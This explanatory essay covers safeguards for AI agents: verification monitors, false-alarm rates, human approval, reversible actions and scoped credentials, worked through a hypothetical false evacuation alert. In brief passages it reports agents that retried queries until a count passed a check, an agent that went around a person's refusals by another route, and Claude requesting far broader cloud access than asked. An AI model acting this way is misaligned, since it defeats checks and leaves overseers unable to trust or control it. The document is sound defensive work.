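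In an experiment with a judge model, wrong counts fell sharply only when the judge saw the results of extra queries and the harness enforced its verdicts. When the judge received only the request and the response, it could not tell a wrong count from a right one. Agents gave wrong counts in 71.7% of faulty runs when its verdict was advice and in 70.8% when the harness blocked the counts it rejected. When the judge also received the query results, it flagged 82.4% of faulty runs. Agents that received this verdict as advice still gave wrong counts in 71.2% of faulty runs, because they reported the flagged count in 77.4% of the runs the judge had flagged. Blocking the flagged counts reduced wrong answers to 6.1% of faulty runs.

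Hiding the failed count from the agent also matters. In a variant of the harness that accepted only verified counts but left the failed one visible, the open models gave wrong answers in 8.8% of runs and the GPT-5.6 models in 33.9%. About half of the open models' errors came from agents that kept changing the query until another count passed, then reported that count.

These findings seem to conflict with the gains from warnings in Panthi and Abdelfattah's tests, probably because those warnings listed other tools. A warning helps most when the agent has a better option than reporting the number. When Dip and colleagues added a list of other tools to their own warning, wrong answers from the open models fell to 37.2%.

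### What SilentGuard gives up

SilentGuard mostly prevents wrong answers by giving no answer. In the faulty runs, the open models said they couldn't determine the count 95.8% of the time. Correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. (There were some correct answers to lose because one of the six faults usually left the requested count unchanged.)

Per 100 faulty runs, SilentGuard therefore prevents about 72 wrong answers and loses 14 right ones. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a fifth (14/72) as much harm as a right answer does good. The results were worse on tasks where agents had to list the matching records. With kinds of fault the researchers added later, SilentGuard prevented 26 wrong lists per 100 runs and lost 50 right ones, so a wrong list would have to do about twice as much harm as a right one does good for the system to be worthwhile.

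Most services work correctly most of the time. If a quarter of runs had a silent fault, an unprotected agent would answer 90% of the counting tasks, and 24.6% of its answers would be wrong. With SilentGuard, it would answer 67%, and 3.3% of those answers would be wrong.

After finalizing the design, Dip and colleagues also wrote six new kinds of counting fault and ran the harness on them without a model. Wrong answers fell from 61.1% to 24.5%, and all the remaining ones came from faults that left the counts consistent with each other. A version that tried to repair bad counts by another route gave more right answers, but 49 of the counts it marked as verified were wrong. Users are likely to trust a verified number more than an ordinary one, so this kind of error is worse than reporting that the count is unavailable.

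The agent is more likely to reach a right answer when the system can report what is wrong with the request. On the nine real APIs whose documentation contained a misnamed filter, wrong answers from the open models fell from 89.8% to 21.3%, and right answers rose from 3.5% to 69.5%. The check against the published list of parameters was enough to achieve this, because it turned a silent fault into an error that the agent could correct. That check didn't help when the documentation instead gave the wrong format for a date. In that case, the full system cut wrong answers from 97.1% to 20.0%, but only 2.9% of answers were right.

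### Reading the record after a change

SilentGuard checks results that an agent reads. For an action that changes a record, the natural check is to fetch the record afterwards and compare it with the request. Dip and colleagues list this among their exact checks but did not test it.

Reading the record back catches silent faults, such as a cancellation that returned 200 but left the order active. It doesn't catch a change to the wrong record. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the agent cancelled an order for the wrong customer named Yara. Reading that order back would have shown it as cancelled, just as the agent expected.

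The harness can combine the street check that prevented this mistake in the experiment with a read afterwards:

```python
def safe_cancel(order_id, street_from_user):
    order = shop.get_order(order_id)
    if order.street != street_from_user:
        return "ask the user"

    shop.cancel_order(order_id)

    if shop.get_order(order_id).status != "cancelled":
        return "cancellation not confirmed"
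    return "done"
```

The check has to compare the streets before the order is cancelled, because afterwards the wrong customer has already lost an order. The street it compares with the record must come from the conversation. If the agent filled it in from that record, the two would always match. Gurram suggests similarly comparing a call's arguments with the city or patient in the request.

### Why most flags can be false alarms

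A monitor that performs well in an experiment can be frustrating in service, because real faults are much rarer than planted ones. The judge that received SilentGuard's extra queries flagged 82.4% of faulty runs and 13.9% of clean ones. Suppose that 2% of an agent's runs are faulty. Of 10,000 runs, 200 are faulty and the judge flags 165 of them. It also flags 1,362 of the 9,800 clean runs. The probability that a flagged run is faulty is

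0.824 × 0.02 / (0.824 × 0.02 + 0.139 × 0.98) ≈ 0.108

so only about 11% of flags are right. The result depends heavily on how common faults are:

| Share of runs that are faulty | Flags per 10,000 runs | Flags that are right |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 1,397 | 0.6% |
| 2% | 1,527 | 10.8% |
| 10% | 2,075 | 39.7% |
| 25% | 3,103 | 66.4% |

When 2% of runs are faulty, only 10.8% of the runs the judge flags are actually faulty. Catching every faulty run would raise that share only to 12.8%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 13.9% to 1.39% would raise it to about 55%.

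Most of the flags raised by Naagarajan and Streif's detector are also false alarms when failures are rare. At a threshold that flags 10% of good runs, 25% of its flags are correct if 5% of runs fail, and 6% are correct if 1% fail. They recommend using it to decide which runs people should review first.

Low false-alarm rates also add up over a long run. Panthi and Abdelfattah's monitor wrongly flags 1.39% of good results. If an agent makes 50 calls and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9861⁵⁰, or about 50%.

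An exact invariant is attractive because in principle it never fails on a correct result. In practice it can, since a live total may change between two queries and some services only estimate their totals. The count identity raised no false alarms on 25 live queries or on 49 correct answers that the researchers replayed. For 74 results without a false alarm, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 4% on the false-alarm rate.

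How many false alarms a team can accept depends on what a flag triggers. Repeating a search takes little time, so a monitor can trigger a repeat even if nine flags in ten are wrong. If nine in ten calls to the duty officer were false alarms, the officer would soon start ignoring them.

### The Northfield alert under each check

None of these checks would reliably stop the false alert. A helper model like Gecko's would compare the call with the transcript and find that the hazard, district and severity match. In a rehearsal, the simulated service would deliver the alert and the judge would conclude that the agent had warned the residents. The alert would also pass AgentScope's rule about purpose, because an agent that believes there is a fire has good reason to send one.

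Checking actions against rules from the instructions works somewhat better. A rule that the duty officer must approve every evacuation helps, because the trace shows whether the officer did. "Never send an alert during an exercise" helps only if the monitor can tell that an exercise is under way. If the monitor read the whole transcript while the agent read only summaries, it would catch an exercise announcement that a summary had dropped. It would still miss an exercise that the crews never announced.

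Checking invariants would not catch this error, because a consistent but fictional event breaks none of them. The alert reached 18,412 phones, exactly the number in the district, and reading the record back would confirm that. The people who plan an exercise try to make its events fit together, so the reports of smoke, the two missing people and the order to clear the area are as consistent as they would be in a real fire.

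The harness therefore needs evidence from outside the radio channel, such as a heat sensor in the warehouse or emergency calls from the public. Take the earlier assumption that 95 of every 100 transcripts like this one come from real fires and five from drills. Suppose also that someone phones the emergency number within two minutes in 90% of real fires and 5% of drills. If nobody phones, the odds of a real fire fall from 19 to 1 to

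19 × 0.10 / 0.95 = 2 to 1

which is a probability of 67%. If somebody does phone, the odds rise to 342 to 1.

A harness could send the alert at once if there is a call and ask the duty officer if there isn't. On these numbers, false alerts sent without asking would fall from five per 100 transcripts to one per 400. But alerts for about ten of the 95 real fires would be delayed until the officer answered, and the others would be delayed by up to two minutes while the harness waited for a call.

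## Human review and limits on the damage

If the automated checks leave doubt about the Northfield alert, the harness can ask the duty officer to review it. People find failures that software misses, including about 70% of the silent failures in Wu's assistant, but only after hours or days of wrong results. The duty officer, however, has to judge the evacuation order before it goes out, and the request looks the same in a drill as in a fire.

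### A report formatted like any other

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a US military intelligence report falsely stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had produced the report with a chatbot, as Lillis and Cohen reported for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026).

Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format for intelligence reports. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the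 report more closely and found the error.

This was a report that people acted on, not a tool call, so it is weak evidence about agents, but it does show that a reviewer needs to see the evidence behind an output. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes the report as "formatted like any other", and commanders treated it as accurate. The mistake wasn't visible in the report's form and came to light only when someone looked at the underlying evidence. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that nobody has disclosed which checks the report went through earlier, so the case can't show that any particular kind of review failed.

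To send alerts faster, the crime-alert app Citizen had staff review them after they went out. Its AI sent the first notification without staff input, and staff then added context from later radio clips or removed private details, a source told 404 Media. Editing a post helps people who open it later, but those who have already read the notification may never see the change.

### How often people approve without checking

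Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so that rate doesn't prove users are careless. In a better test, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary requests, and 13.6% of them rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

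Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for this classifier as the new default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work. But the planted commands were openly dangerous, unlike most well-formed wrong actions.

Human testers rejected only six (5%) of the 116 planted commands that the classifier let through. Adding their decisions to the classifier's would have raised the share of planted commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. A reviewer who saw only a few difficult requests might do better than testers who had clicked through dozens.

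*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues for asking reviewers for approval less often. It contrasts a reviewer who gets five requests and reads each one with one who gets three hundred and approves a malicious request out of habit. The results in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) complicate this argument. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of those seven.

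Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They got fewer approval requests (10.9 on average instead of 18) but approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The groups aren't perfectly comparable, since the second group reviewed only actions covered by their own "ask" rules. Still, fewer requests did not make them stricter. Some approvals may also have been deliberate. In the group that decided on everything, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while 35% let the assistant read private messages.

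The approval request itself is often the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched to automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect. For example, a user who approves `python3 setup.py` authorises whatever code the script contains.

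### What the reviewer should see

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much people's decisions improve when they see more information. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into `report.csv` and then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer can detect the violation only by knowing where the file's contents came from.

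Eighty volunteers, 20 for each version of the approval screen, made 960 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions:

| What the screen showed | Violations approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's instructions and full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
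| Same facts, with the combined effect stated and linked to evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the instructions, the arguments and the history. Organising those facts brought a further gain, but it might be due to chance. After adjustment, the plausible range runs from a 20-point drop in the share of violations approved to a 4-point rise. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the violations and refused one in seven legitimate requests.

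A clearer display can also make people overconfident. In three user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed errors in long lists of an agent's steps, and that a redesigned display raised their confidence most when they were wrong.

For the Northfield alert, a screen that read "Structure fire, Northfield, evacuate: approve?" would only repeat the agent's conclusion. A more useful screen would show that the order will reach 18,412 phones, that every report of the fire comes from one radio channel, and that nobody has phoned the emergency number from the building. It would also play the original audio and show any gap in it, such as a recording that begins eight minutes after the crews arrived. The announcement of the exercise may have been in that gap. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the fullest screen took people 17 seconds longer than the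 barest one, which is short compared with the two minutes the officer may need to respond at all.

### Agents that don't ask

Agents could put the question to the officer themselves, but they tend not to. In Huang and colleagues' tests, agents seldom asked about missing restrictions. *AgentAbstain* (2026) summarises earlier studies with similar results. In one, ten language models asked for clarification too rarely, and even more rarely as a conversation went on. In another, agents given incomplete requests tended to invent the missing arguments.

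An agent may not ask for clarification even when a request is plainly ambiguous. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a company's operating loss carryforward when the table lists figures for both 2018 and 2019. Models often pick one reading and answer. The paper's training method rewards a model for asking when a question is ambiguous, but gives no bonus merely for not asking when the question is clear.

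Such training should help when the duty officer says "alert people near the warehouse", which could mean two streets or the whole district. It would help less with the drill, because a transcript missing the drill announcement doesn't look ambiguous. In the main illustration of *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the agent questions the user after a tool call has failed, but the call that sends the false alert wouldn't fail.

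It is safer for the harness to require a question whenever the action could do serious harm, however sure the agent is. Take the earlier assumption that 95 of every 100 such transcripts come from real fires and five from drills. Let *H* be the harm of a false evacuation and *D* the harm of a two-minute delay in a real one. If the officer always answers correctly, asking is worthwhile when

5*H* > 95*D*

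that is, when a false evacuation does more than 19 times as much harm as the delay. For a fire spreading through an occupied building, it may not.

### Undoing and correcting

Since agents, monitors and reviewers will all miss some errors, engineers also need ways to limit the harm from errors nobody notices in time. How well these work depends on whether the action can be undone. Undoing an action restores the earlier state, as when a shop reopens a cancelled order before anyone has resold the goods. A correction is a second action that leaves the effects of the first in place. If the town marked alert A-2207 as "withdrawn" in its database, 18,412 people would still have read an order to leave.

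Anthropic graded the harm in Claude Code sessions partly by how hard it was to undo. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0 out of 10, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. A company can often restore deleted rows from a backup, but it can't take back code that outsiders have already seen.

Engineers can make some actions reversible. For example, a delete command can move data to a holding area for 30 days, where the credential used to delete it has no access. PocketOS's backups lacked this protection because they were on the volume that the agent erased. Holding deleted data takes extra storage and delays permanent deletion for people who want their data gone.

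A public alert can't be undone, so the reversible steps have to come before it is sent. The agent can draft the message, mark the area on a map and ring the duty officer, who can discard the draft and the marking. In a real fire, this delays the alert until the officer responds. The town should also write a correction in advance, to send to the same phones through the same channel if an alert is wrong. A correction would shorten the confusion, but some people may already have had an accident after leaving home, and some may ignore the next alert.

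### Labels that follow the data

An exercise label tends to get lost as software cuts up and summarises the radio traffic. Hossain and colleagues' monitor solves a similar problem with sensitive files. When an agent writes a new file *z*′ after reading *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, the monitor gives it the origins of all of them:

*L*(*z*′) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ)

The monitor doesn't infer which inputs the agent used, so it can't drop an origin because of a wrong inference. It also keeps "unknown" separate from "allowed" and blocks unknown cases as well as violations. In a test without human reviewers, the monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. Blocking on its verdicts cut the share of harmful effects that one agent carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%.

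The same rule works for exercise labels. The organiser labels the radio traffic, and ordinary code in the harness works out the label of every summary made from it:

```python
def context_of(inputs):
    labels = {item.context for item in inputs}
    if "exercise" in labels:
        return "exercise"
    if labels == {"live"}:
        return "live"
    return "unknown"
```

The harness lets an alert go straight out only if the result is "live".

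The rule leans toward holding alerts back, so it can stop real ones. A summary that covers both the warehouse drill and a real crash across town inherits the label "exercise", and so does a report of a crew member who is really hurt during the drill. The harness should send these alerts to the officer, which takes about two minutes each, because residents would miss real events if it discarded them. Traffic without a label is harder to handle. If most traffic is unlabeled, the officer will get a request for nearly every incident and may start approving them by habit. The rule also can't help an outside app like the one in Frederick, which had only the audio.

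### Credentials for exercises

The alert service can issue two credentials, one that reaches the public and one that reaches only a set of test phones. At the start of a drill, the organiser replaces the agent's public credential with the test one. If the agent then mistakes the drill for a fire and orders an evacuation, only the test phones will receive the order. A credential limited to staging would have protected PocketOS in the same way, provided the agent had no access to any other credential.

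Someone may forget to change the credential back after the drill. The next real alert would then go to the test phones and return status 200, so no error would reveal the mistake. An expiry time on the exercise credential prevents this. If the drill is scheduled for 14:00 to 16:00, the service rejects the credential with an error after 16:00, and the harness calls the officer. The harness shouldn't switch to the live credential by itself, because the drill may be running late.

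During those two hours the agent can't warn anyone about a real fire. The town can reduce this risk by copying every exercise alert to the officer, who keeps a live credential, or by running a second agent on the channels the drill doesn't use.

### Delayed and staged sending

A delay gives people a chance to stop a wrong action. The harness could show the alert to the officer and hold it for two minutes. It would also need a rule for what to do if the officer doesn't respond, since sending the alert risks a false evacuation and holding it longer risks leaving people in a fire.

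Staged sending shortens the wait for the people in most danger. The alert goes immediately to the two streets beside the warehouse, and to the rest of Northfield two minutes later unless the officer cancels it. People on those two streets are also well placed to report that there is no fire, as the commenter in the Frederick building did.

Suppose that the two streets have 400 phones, and that the officer responds within two minutes 90% of the time and is always right. For 95 fires and five drills, the rules compare as follows:

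| Rule | Phones wrongly alerted | Delay in the 95 real fires |
|---|---:|---|
| Send at once | 92,060 | None |
| Send after two minutes unless cancelled | 9,206 | Up to two minutes |
| Send only after approval | 0 | Over two minutes in about 10 fires |
| Two streets at once, the rest after two minutes unless cancelled | 11,006 | None for the two streets, up to two minutes for the rest |

Staged sending does nearly as well as the plain delay on false alerts, and it warns the nearest residents immediately. It suits a fire better than a gas cloud, which may threaten people further away first.

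The zero in the third row assumes that the officer never errs. If the officer made mistakes as often as the volunteers using Hossain and colleagues' best screen, about one of the five drills would still empty the district, and the officer would refuse alerts for 13 or 14 of the 95 real fires. A trained officer who can hear the radio should do better than volunteers judging office tasks, but requiring approval can still cause deaths as well as delays, because the officer may refuse an alert for a real fire.

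A short delay also helps only if someone notices the mistake quickly. UC Davis took 17 minutes to send its correction, and holding every active-shooter warning for that long would be indefensible.

### Small limits on scope

The town could also let the agent alert at most 500 phones without the officer's approval. This limit doesn't depend on anyone judging whether the fire is real, so it works even when everyone is fooled. A false alert would then reach less than 3% of the district.

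The limit has to count phones over a period, such as an hour. Otherwise an agent trying to reach all of Northfield could send 37 separate alerts, each within the limit. Hossain and colleagues describe this kind of violation, in which no single step looks forbidden. An agent might do this without any bad intent. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one person refused several of an agent's requests and found that it carried on by another route. Several others described agents that stayed inside the workspace they were allowed to use but did more than the practitioners wanted.

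The alert service should therefore enforce the limit through the agent's credential, so that a different plan or a new prompt can't change it. The credential should also grant only the access the job needs. Anthropic describes a case in which someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing data. Claude chose a role with full control of the cloud account, but the classifier stopped it.

In a real fire that threatens the whole district, the other 17,912 phones get no warning until the officer approves it. If a second fire starts within the hour, the allowance may already be used up. To choose the limit, the town can decide how many people it would accept alarming by mistake, then check how often the first warning in past fires had to reach more people than that. If most did, the limit will regularly delay warnings, and the town needs an officer who can respond within seconds.
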